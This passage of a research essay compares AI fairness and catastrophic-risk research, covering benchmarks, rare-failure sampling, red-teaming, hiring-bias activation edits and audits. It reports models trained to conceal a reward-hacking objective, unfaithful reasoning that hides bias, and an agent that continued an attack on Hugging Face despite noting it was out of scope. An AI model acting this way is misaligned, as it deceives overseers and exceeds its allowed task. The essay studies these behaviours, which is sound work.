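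A test with a high correlation can still be useful, since users benefit if capable models really do repeat fewer misconceptions. But its score can't show whether safety work contributed anything. A low correlation doesn't show that a test is good either, because random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

The newer evidence is more complicated, because the same safety benchmark can track capability closely or barely at all, depending on which score a developer reports. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can judge if records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. Models with more general knowledge were better at this overall (a correlation of 0.71), but hardly better at recognising harmless records as harmless (0.16).

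R-Judge's main score has another fault. It combines the share of unsafe records that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. Just over half of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record "unsafe" scores 0.69. Five of the 21 models score lower than this, although all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

The benchmarks also ranked the models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best safety score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. But on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the worst result. AgentHarm's score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries but lacks the ability to finish can also look safe.

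Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between the two benchmarks with seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared with 18 models (0.02). Results from a handful of models can mislead, and 18 is still a small sample.

So the 2024 warning still applies, but it is too simple to say that safety benchmarks measure capability. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports early signs from several benchmarks that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. Developers would need to repeat the comparison for each new test and generation of models.

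### Rare failures and small groups

Suppose the hiring assistant's developer wants to know how often it obeys an instruction hidden in a CV, and sees no failures in 3,000 trials. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 / n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

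Suppose that 300 of the trials were in one language. For that language alone, the same rule gives a limit of about 1%. An assistant that failed once in every 200 trials in this language, and never in any other, would have a 22% chance of passing all 3,000 trials.

If the assistant handles a million applications a day, a 0.1% failure rate would mean 1,000 failures a day. If 100,000 of those applications are in the less-tested language, a 1% failure rate in that language would also mean 1,000 failures. The test therefore can't rule out that all the failures affect speakers of that language.

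Catastrophic-risk researchers testing for rare failures and fairness researchers testing small groups therefore have the same sampling problem, which is too few relevant trials. If the developer draws trials at random from a mix in which the language makes up 10%, it will need about 30,000 to get 3,000 in that language. Running 3,000 trials in that language and 3,000 in the others would bring both limits down to 0.1% with only 6,000 trials. Survey researchers call this stratified sampling and routinely use it to study minorities.

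Failure rates are harder to bound when there are more groups. If a developer runs 300 trials in each of ten languages and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate in any one language, considered alone, is below 1%. To be 95% confident about all ten at once, it can only claim that each rate is below about 1.8%.

Some failures are so dangerous that sampling alone is not enough, because showing that a failure happens less than once in a million trials would take about three million trials without one. A red team may find such a failure much sooner. A joint team could red-team each language or group separately, then use stratified sampling to estimate how common the failures are.

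The rule of three also requires independent trials and a grader that catches every failure. If the 3,000 trials are 100 questions reworded 30 times each, they count as far fewer than 3,000 independent trials. If the grader misses three failures in ten, the limit for 300 clean trials rises from 1% to about 1.4%. Attackers are a bigger problem because they keep trying different wordings, so their prompts are not a random sample of ordinary use.

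Government AI institutes ran into several of these difficulties in a joint exercise led by Singapore. Institutes and officials from countries including Japan, Kenya, France and the UK tested two open models in ten languages. Their report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), covers five kinds of harm and more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The strength of the models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The reliability of the AI model that graded the answers varied in the same way, so people had to check its work.

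If the prompts were spread evenly, each combination of language and harm had about 120. Even with no failures, the true failure rate for a combination could then be as high as 2.5%. The exercise was more useful for improving the method, since it showed the need for culturally appropriate translations and clearer instructions for human graders. It is also one of the best examples of work that serves both communities, because it examined whether protection against misuse is equally good for speakers of different languages.

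### Testing from outside

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that the communities work on shared problems through joint red-teaming and jointly designed evaluations. The best-known public attempt was in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), written for the White House, describes it as the first public event of its kind. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reports that 2,244 people took part, an average of about 74 messages each. They tested models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta.

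The contest included challenges on both communities' concerns. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports that participants could try to provoke demographic bias, political misinformation, cybersecurity breaches or claims that the AI was sentient. But the challenges were separate, so a participant could look for bias without considering security. The organisers published a report in 2024, and OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces its summary.

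The 2024 event was narrower and perhaps more useful. Participants examined one model and practised reporting its flaws, according to *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They all used Inspect, testing software from the UK's AI Safety Institute. *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a prizewinner's account published by CSET, explains that they had to find flaws missing from the model card. Model cards came from fairness research, so participants were using a safety institute's software to correct a fairness tool.

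The problems outsiders can find in an AI system depend on their access to it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish three kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access lets them examine and modify the model's internal workings. Outside-the-box access covers training data, documentation, internal test results and other information about how the developer built the system.

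An auditor with black-box access to the hiring assistant could run the paired applications and measure the penalty for a career gap. White-box access would help the auditor investigate whether the assistant recognises that it is being tested. The auditor would need outside-the-box access to discover that recruiters had been instructed to reward a "strong career history". A joint audit could need all three kinds of access. The paper argues for more access and for safeguards against leaks, but doesn't measure how many more flaws auditors would find. It was itself a form of exchange, since researchers from Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, helped write it, and it was presented at FAccT.

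Outsiders also need somewhere to report what they find. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, argue that AI is far behind software security in this respect. They propose standard flaw reports, legal protection for researchers who test in good faith, and a way to send each report to every developer the flaw may affect. Researchers could use the same form to report a jailbreak or unequal treatment. But a jailbreak is usually easier to reproduce, and one transcript may be enough to demonstrate it, while demonstrating discrimination may take hundreds of paired applications. A form designed only for single incidents would therefore suit security researchers better.

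### One benchmark for misuse and fairness

Roytburg and Miller recommend that the two communities share benchmarks. In their example, a model would have to resist jailbreaks and meet standards of fairness between groups. They haven't built this benchmark or specified how to score it.

The table shows scores for three imaginary models. The resistance score is the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses. The fairness score is 100 minus the difference, in percentage points, between the model's refusal rates for harmless requests from two groups. The last column is the average of the two scores.

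| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused, group A | Harmless requests refused, group B | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 99% | 5% | 25% | 89.5 |
| Q | 84% | 5% | 10% | 89.5 |
| R | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100 |

P and Q get the same score, although P refuses a quarter of group B's harmless requests and Q answers 16% of the harmful requests. R scores highest because it refuses everything, much as a program that always answers "unsafe" does well on R-Judge. A separate pass mark for each part, which is closer to what Roytburg and Miller describe, prevents a good result on one from making up for a bad result on the other. But if the pass mark is 90, P fails on fairness, Q fails on resistance, and only R passes.

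Reporting resistance and fairness separately would distinguish P from Q. To expose R, the benchmark would also have to report how often each group gets help with harmless requests. If P's filter reacts to words common in group B's dialect, the developer could retrain it and use these figures to check whether the gap narrows without more harmful requests getting through. Testing the filter at several levels of strictness would show whether the new version is better or only more lenient.

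A shared benchmark would be most valuable where the two properties affect each other, as they do across languages. Averaging a model's resistance to misuse over ten languages could hide one in which its safeguards are weak. That weakness would concern fairness researchers because speakers of that language get less protection, and catastrophic-risk researchers because an attacker can switch to it. Both groups would want to see the result for the worst language, based on enough trials to be reliable.

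## Have methods from one community solved problems in the other?

Researchers can borrow a method from another field without a joint project, by reading a paper and trying its technique on a different problem. Alignment researchers have used tools for looking inside models to reduce racial and gender bias in hiring decisions, with good results in tests on open models. That work drew on an older technique for removing gender from a model's internal representations, which alignment researchers had adopted from bias research. Auditing is a weaker example, because alignment researchers use the same word as fairness researchers but seem to have borrowed little else from them.

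### Race and gender in hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models 111 real CVs from IT workers and asked whether to interview each applicant. They varied only the name and pronouns, to suggest that the applicant was a Black or white man or woman. Economists have long used such paired applications to detect discrimination by human employers.

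Every prompt also told the model not to discriminate, in one of four wordings. This worked when the prompts contained little context, and interview rates hardly differed between groups. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the racial gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, even after the researchers cut the passages about diversity from Meta's text.

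Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude reversed its decision on 63 CVs when the name changed, and it never mentioned race or gender in its reasoning. For example, it accepted one CV under the name Tamika Williams, citing 20 years of experience, and rejected the same CV under the name Todd Baker, partly for its outdated format.

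Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks edited the models' activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next:

1. They ran the model on invented scenarios that differed in a person's race, and averaged the activations for each group.
2. They subtracted one average from the other, rescaled each number by its usual spread, and shrank the result to length one. This gave a direction u that roughly stands for race.
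3. They found b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u.
4. For every new activation v, they moved its position along u to the midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Suppose the white group's average position is 3 and the Black group's is −1, so the midpoint is 1. Applicants at 2.6 and −0.4 both move to 1, so they no longer differ along this direction. Everything at right angles to it stays the same. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender at every layer of the model.

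In four open models, the gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the CVs had no names and the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group. Scores on a general-knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

The edit had a larger side effect on how many applicants were recommended for interviews. With the realistic prompts, Gemma-3 12B recommended 53.5% of applicants before the edit and 67.0% after it, while Mistral's rate fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain Gemma's rise of 13.5 points. Closing a 12-point racial gap by raising everyone to the favoured group's rate would add only 6 points to the average, and closing an equally large gender gap in the same way would add another 6. That makes 12 points in total, so the edit must have changed some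 decisions for other reasons.

### Later tests and criticism

Other researchers have confirmed that instructions are unreliable. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested five models on Japanese CVs and found a small preference for women. Telling the models to ignore gender did not meaningfully reduce this preference, but removing names eliminated nearly all of it. However, *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of 18 models, reports that subtle cultural markers still led to bias in anonymised CVs. Asking for a rationale tended to make the bias worse.

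The evidence for editing activations is more mixed. Two months before Karvonen and Marks, Nguyen and Tan (2025) tried a related method on two much smaller models in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They searched for a part of the activations that, when swapped between two applicants, had the same effect as swapping the applicants' names. Averaging this part across applicants reduced the bias of one model, Gemma 2B, by 37% to 57%, but the method could fail when the prompt's format changed.

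The two studies used models of different sizes, located race in the models differently and edited different numbers of layers, so it is unclear why one edit carried over to new prompts so much better than the other. Nguyen and Tan also found that telling Gemma not to discriminate could more than double its bias in hiring. Stronger wording made it reject everyone, which produced a perfect fairness score.

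The bias doesn't always run in the direction that Karvonen and Marks observed. Nguyen and Tan's Gemma favoured white and Asian applicants over Black and Latino ones. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of 14 models, found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while models released since 2024 favoured women or neither sex. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive language in a job advertisement can lead a model to favour non-white applicants, and that language about cultural fit can count against them. Moving everyone to the midpoint therefore avoids the problem with a correction that pushes every decision towards one group, which would help with some models and do harm with others.

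In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) reused the hiring task to study bias that might not show in a model's answers. They found a direction in the model's activations that represents how expert a person seems. Pushing Gemma-2-2B's activations towards "expert" raised its hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 25%. They report that gender, race and income can affect this internal measure even when the model's answers show no difference. The evidence for gender and race is uncertain, though, because the caption to their main chart mentions no significant differences for either and doesn't specify the measure.

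### Whose problem was it?

Karvonen was an independent researcher with a grant from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and Marks worked at Anthropic. They took the paired CVs and the invented scenarios from earlier research on discrimination and wrote the paper without a co-author from a fairness research group.

They also had a second purpose, which was to study whether people can monitor an AI system by reading its reasoning. A LessWrong post about the paper, *Race and gender bias as an example of unfaithful chain of thought*, is mainly about this question and describes the section on removing the bias as "tangential". Hiring bias suits the question because it is a hidden influence that researchers did not have to introduce themselves. Commenters objected that the prompts lacked proper job descriptions and that the study had no comparison with further training. The author agreed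 that both changes were worth trying.

So fairness research supplied a test, and alignment research supplied a remedy. But fairness researchers have used the paper's warning about prompts more than the remedy. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite the paper for that warning and tested only remedies that work without access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. An employer who rents a commercial model can't access its weights, so only the company that runs the model could apply the edit.

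Roytburg and Miller suggest that interpretability in safety research and transparency in ethics research could connect, since both deal with systems whose inner workings nobody can see. In this case, interpretability made decisions more equal but not more transparent, because a rejected applicant still gets no explanation.

The method also depends on knowing what the model should ignore. An employer could use pairs of applications to find the hiring assistant's direction for career gaps. But that direction might also carry information about how recent someone's experience is, which a recruiter could reasonably want to keep.

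### Removing a concept

The idea of a direction for gender came from research on bias. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found a gender direction in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. They removed it from words that should be neutral, such as "programmer". Later researchers tried to remove concepts more completely. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues showed that removing a single direction from one set of word embeddings could stop any linear classifier, the simplest kind, from recovering gender. More flexible classifiers still recovered it with over 90% accuracy.

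Two of those researchers then worked with Nora Belrose and others on *LEACE* (2023), which gives an exact formula for the smallest edit that prevents any linear classifier from telling groups apart. *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024), which applies the formula to speech recognition, explains that a linear classifier cannot distinguish groups whose average activations coincide. Belrose also co-wrote a 2025 paper on how models refuse requests, from which Karvonen and Marks took their midpoint edit. Their edit lacks LEACE's guarantee because it rescales the direction, so the groups' averages may not coincide exactly afterwards. The evidence for their edit is the change in interview rates.

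Removing the non-linear traces as well can erase useful information. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports a test on short professional biographies. In one setting, a classifier could guess a person's gender 56.8% of the time and their occupation 68.5% of the time. A more thorough edit lowered the figure for gender to 54.0%, but it also lowered the figure for occupation to 54.2%. *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, reports that a model's next layer can sometimes recover what an edit removed.

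### The biographies become a test for interpretability

The biographies come from Bias in Bios, a dataset that Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues presented at the main fairness conference in 2019. They wanted to know how automated recruitment might treat men and women in the same occupation. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used the dataset for a different purpose in *Sparse Feature Circuits*.

Marks and colleagues were concerned about the problem behind reward-seeking, that good behaviour and the overseer's approval can coincide throughout training. They built a simple version of this problem from biographies of professors and nurses. In the training data, all the professors were of one sex and all the nurses of the other, so a classifier could label every training example correctly by learning gender instead of occupation.

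Their method, SHIFT, uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features that people can often interpret. A person looks at the features that most affect the classifier and switches off those unrelated to the job. The table shows how each classifier did on new biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation.

| Classifier | Matches occupation | Matches gender | Accuracy for the worst-served group |
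|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, SHIFT did almost as well as training on balanced data. Developers may not have balanced data when the unwanted signal is an overseer's approval. But while the person using SHIFT could easily recognise gender as irrelevant, a feature for "what the overseer wants to hear" could be much harder to recognise.

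An earlier study, *FIND* (2020), also suggests caution. Crowdworkers looked at word clouds for a classifier's features and voted on which to switch off. This reduced gender bias on the biographies but increased it on two datasets of abusive comments, where many features mixed abuse with words about gender. Switching off every feature that involved gender mostly solved this problem.

Other interpretability researchers soon turned SHIFT into a benchmark. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automates the human's part and scores an autoencoder by how much of the possible improvement it achieves:

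score = (accuracy after the edit − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced data − original accuracy).

By this formula, the table's SHIFT result without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used the biographies to test autoencoders specialised in rare concepts. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) used the same biographies, and its method needed fewer features and less computing time than SHIFT.

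Interpretability researchers have therefore found the dataset very useful, but mostly not for its original purpose. In their tests, gender stands for any signal that a model should ignore. A high score is evidence that a tool can remove such a signal cleanly, but it is of little help in deciding whether anyone should sort job applicants by their biographies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that each field may invoke the other's concerns without changing its own priorities. That warning fits the benchmark fairly well, but it would be harsh to apply it to this work as a whole, since Marks went on to study hiring bias directly.

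### Two kinds of audit

Fairness auditors usually know what they are testing for. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, for example, tested for unequal treatment in 24,024 pairs of applications per model. Audit results can matter in court. The same paper reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California allowed class-action claims of discrimination by race, sex and age to proceed against Workday, which makes screening software.

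Alignment auditors often don't know what they are looking for. In a 2025 experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a form of reward hacking as its objective and to conceal it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

Human teams are hard to assemble and can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced them with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and was trained not to confess to it. The agent talks to the model, then makes ten guesses about the behaviour, and succeeds if any guess is right.

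With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool, which had another model write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for looking inside the model helped with some targets but did worse overall, which complicates the argument for giving outside auditors access to a model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own.

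Both kinds of audit test a system outside its normal use, and they sometimes use similar techniques. One planted behaviour was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The agent found it by comparing how the model treated people from different AI companies, much as a fairness auditor compares how a system treats applicants with different names. But there is no sign that the technique came from fairness research. The paper cites no fairness audits, and none of the 14 planted behaviours is discrimination against a social group.

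The purposes also differ. A fairness audit can hold a company accountable for a system it uses, while these exercises measure how good the auditors and their tools are. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that one field may rediscover the other's ideas without citing them. Alignment researchers may have done this with auditing, or they may simply have taken the ordinary word "audit" from accounting.

They could still borrow something useful by including, in a future set of target models, one that penalises applicants for career gaps while giving respectable reasons for its decisions. Karvonen and Marks's results suggest that reading the model's explanations would not reveal the penalty, but that comparing paired applications, identical except for the gap, probably would.

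Samuel Marks is an author of the SHIFT paper, the hiring study, the 2025 experiment and *AuditBench*, and Aaron Mueller worked on SHIFT and the later study of perceived expertise. Much of this exchange has therefore depended on a few people.

### A safety filter that removed women

A method that reduces one harm can increase another. In 2022, OpenAI filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for its image generator DALL·E 2. This was safety work only in a broad sense, since explicit images are not a catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* compares two versions of an earlier generator, one trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced mostly images of men, and the filtered version produced almost exclusively images of men.

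OpenAI had set the filter to catch nearly every bad image, even though this meant removing many harmless ones. When the company counted words in the captions across the whole dataset, it found that the filter had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. It suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the filter itself might be biased. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* later gave the same two explanations.

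The correction gave more weight to the kinds of images that the filter had removed too often. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance. To do this without listing every category, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered data, and weighted each image by

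w = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image).

An image with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original values. OpenAI notes that Choi and colleagues used a similar approach in a 2019 paper on making generative models fairer, so a fairness method corrected a distortion caused by a safety method.

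The repair only undid the filter's effect, and a model trained on the original data already showed chief executives mostly as men. OpenAI seems to have dealt with some of the remaining imbalance by changing users' prompts. The AI Incident Database lists a 2022 *New Scientist* report that DALL·E 2 appeared to be covertly adding "black" or "female" to some of them.

Safety filters can also interfere with a fairness measure. When Hoffstedde and colleagues replaced the names on their Japanese CVs with a placeholder, the change conflicted with GPT-4o's content filter, and the model refused 42% of the requests.

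## Should the two communities integrate at all?

Fairness and catastrophic-risk researchers have borrowed each other's methods without merging their fields, so they may not need closer integration. Some people want the two groups to integrate their work on shared problems. Others prefer a coordinated division of labour, in which each group keeps its speciality and passes on its results. Still others think the groups want different things and should stay apart or argue in public.

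### Four modes of engagement

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways in which researchers deal with the divide.

| Mode | What researchers do | What it can achieve | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other side | Exposes hidden assumptions and shows whose evidence counts | Personal attacks put off newcomers and people with mixed views |
| Disengagement | Refuse to discuss the disagreement | Reduces friction for a while | Caricatures of both fields survive |
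| Compartmentalised coexistence | Share conferences but keep separate agendas | Keeps both groups visible and on speaking terms | Nobody studies problems that involve both fields |
| Critical bridging | Set out their disagreements and work together where they can | Produces joint tests, standards and policy proposals | A compromise may weaken justified criticism |

They favour critical bridging, specifically working on shared problems rather than trying to merge communities or worldviews. Two researchers could design a test together while disagreeing about how much the distant future matters.

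Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also concede that confrontation, when it rests on careful scholarship, can reveal who decides which research counts as "serious" and which questions get funding. They left out cases where the two fields' goals may be incompatible. They acknowledge that they may therefore underrate confrontation where a compromise would let a company look responsible without changing much.

They base their case for bridging on the overlap between the two literatures, not on a comparison of what researchers achieved in each mode. They also define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, which is hard to tell apart from an ordinary choice of topic. For example, a paper on loan decisions may leave out loss of control because that risk has nothing to do with loans.

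### The case for integration

Supporters of integration point to mechanisms that cause both kinds of harm. For example, training a model hard on pooled ratings can exaggerate the raters' bias and encourage reward hacking, so a researcher who studies only one of these may miss how they interact. Separate fields also duplicate work, and each overlooks problems that the other could help it see.

Kasirzadeh also argues on political grounds, in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, that a safety agenda limited to extinction leads to worse governance, while a wider one can save lives now and build institutions that help protect the distant future. For example, a regulator that had spent years inspecting hiring systems would already have staff and legal powers when it needed to inspect more dangerous systems.

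Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask, but don't answer, whether a single framework could treat today's bias and a future loss of control as points on a continuum of people losing power over decisions. An applicant who can't contest a rejection and an operator who can't stop an AI agent would then have versions of the same problem. Even if the framework held up, the applicant would need a right of appeal and the operator would need a working off switch, and different people know how to provide these.

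The two literatures may be converging anyway. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a computer to compare the meaning of titles and abstracts from both, and found that they became more alike over the years, mainly because catastrophic-risk papers moved closer to the typical fairness paper. They warn that AI writing tools may explain some of the recent change by making all scientific prose more similar.

### The case for dividing the work

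Few people have time to become good at both tracing a circuit inside a neural network and interviewing people about a rejected benefit claim. General research on scientists offers some support for specialising, since Leahey and colleagues found a productivity penalty only for combining distant fields within a single paper. Some of the co-acting teams that Balakrishnan and colleagues studied were also satisfied with their results.

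An institution can bring results together even if its researchers work separately. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) suggest that a government could assign different concerns to different teams or departments. One department might test the hiring assistant for bias and another for hidden instructions in CVs, and an official would consider both reports.

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, want major machine-learning conferences to use separate submission tracks and reviewers for different kinds of alignment research. A paper on bias would then go to reviewers who know the subject. They cite Roytburg and Miller's network as evidence that the expertise is separate, although they describe it as a citation network when it measured co-authorship.

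When the two groups divide the work, one group's solution can create a problem for the other. OpenAI could correct the DALL·E 2 filter's effect on images of women only because it had checked for one. For a division of labour to be more than two groups working separately, someone therefore has to measure how each group's changes affect the other's results.

### The case for staying apart

Some fairness researchers see the disagreement as political. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed it. *Stochastic Parrots* is a well-known critique of large language models, and DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* responded to the letter by arguing that the harms of AI are "real and present" and follow from what people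 and corporations do. It urged regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. From this point of view, a joint project that looks for the fault inside the model overlooks the people responsible.

One of those authors, the linguist Emily Bender, also rejected the idea of a "schism" in an essay that OODA Loop excerpted. A schism implies a group that was once united, and Bender thinks these two communities never were. If she is right, integration would not restore an earlier unity, so its supporters have to show what it would add.

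Fairness researchers also have reason to fear co-optation, in which "fairness" becomes a label on work they did not shape. In *The Siren Song of AI Safety*, Brian Chen (2023) discusses a speech in which Kamala Harris, then US vice president, defined AI safety to include threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity. Many people applauded, but Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, warned that calling all of this "safety" could narrow both the debate and the remedies. For instance, rejected job applicants might be offered a better-tested hiring system when they wanted the right to sue or no such system at all.

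*Whose Safety?* objects that the field counts catastrophic misuse and alignment failures as safety risks, but classes racism and other discrimination as ethics and treats them as less significant. A fairness researcher who joined a project on those terms would have little influence over its priorities.

Co-optation can happen without bad faith. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and report that public concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised people for long. Campaigners who mainly fear catastrophe therefore have a practical reason to talk about present harms, whether or not they intend to work on them.

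Warnings about catastrophe can also benefit AI companies. According to Bristow and colleagues, they can make the product sound powerful, attract recruits and investors, and draw regulators' attention away from copyright and surveillance. The AI Now Institute's *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* goes further and argues that talk of an arms race and existential risk has helped justify the rushed introduction of unreliable military AI. This can happen even if catastrophic-risk researchers don't support such systems. But a warning can benefit a company and still be correct, as Bristow and colleagues point out in a published summary of their paper.

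Wang gives a more positive reason to keep arguing. At the UK's 2023 summit on AI safety, Harris asked about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs: "is that not existential for her?" Wang values the question because talk of risks to all humanity leaves out whose safety is at stake. Agreeing on a definition of safety might end debate about whose safety matters too early.

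Catastrophic-risk researchers have the opposite fear, that a broader field would lose its focus. If AI could soon escape human control and nobody knows how to prevent it, work on lesser harms can look like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic, a comparison Bristow and colleagues use to explain this view. Another worry is political. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* quotes someone at a 2024 meeting who worried that the term would lump content moderation with bioweapons, and that conservatives would then dismiss all of it as "woke AI".

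Later government decisions only partly support this worry. Britain's institute kept dangerous capabilities in its remit and excluded bias, but US officials removed both "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from their agreement with scientists. Either the narrower term, "AI safety", gave no protection, or officials already associated it with fairness.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is closer to the safety side, writes in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that calls for the other side to step back come overwhelmingly from ethics researchers, while safety researchers seldom object to ethics work. This is his impression of the literature, not a count. A group with more money and political access also has less reason to ask others to step back.

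### More than two sides

Bristow and colleagues think the picture of two camps is misleading. Someone might believe that AI is advancing quickly, doubt that it will cause extinction, support freely available models and still want strict regulation. Neither stereotype fits that person, or many security specialists, open-source developers or people outside the richest countries.

Even the labels "near-term" and "long-term" describe the problems poorly. Discrimination is called a "near-term" problem but will be around for the foreseeable future, while Bristow and colleagues thought "long-term" control problems could cause significant harm within a decade. AI agents have since attacked Hugging Face. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes one agent that noted the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued because the task was otherwise impossible and other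 agents were doing it. The attack was far from a catastrophe, but it makes loss of control harder to dismiss as pure speculation.

Bristow and colleagues find real differences between the two communities. Catastrophic-risk researchers generally expect people will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, while fairness researchers consider this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Catastrophic-risk researchers also tend to count the interests of as many people as possible, including future generations, while fairness researchers tend to give priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. But both groups think technology companies neglect their responsibilities, and they support many of the same regulations.

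They also see a danger in separation. Political scientists have found that people stereotype opponents more easily when they sort themselves into groups that agree on everything. Less sorted groups have more "surprising validators", people whose agreement with the other side carries weight because nobody expected it. An alignment researcher who publicly defends a bias audit would be an example.

Much of their evidence on the conflict comes from news articles, blogs and social media, and they know of no comprehensive map of people's views. A long list of disagreements is compatible with two large clusters that have many exceptions. Still, if there are many exceptions, many people could join a shared project without first overcoming the hostility between the clusters.

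### Does attention to one risk reduce attention to the other?

In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Many critics agree with the editorial that warnings about extinction distract from present harm, though *Big bang, low bar* (2024) disputes it.

Häggström explains why growing alarm about catastrophic risk may or may not reduce funding for fairness research. Suppose each field receives $10 million, and the alarm raises funding for catastrophic-risk research to $16 million. If the total stays at $20 million, fairness research falls to $4 million. If the alarm also makes people care more about AI in general, and the total rises to $28 million, fairness research gets $12 million. Fairness research loses money only if total funding grows by less than funding for catastrophic-risk research.

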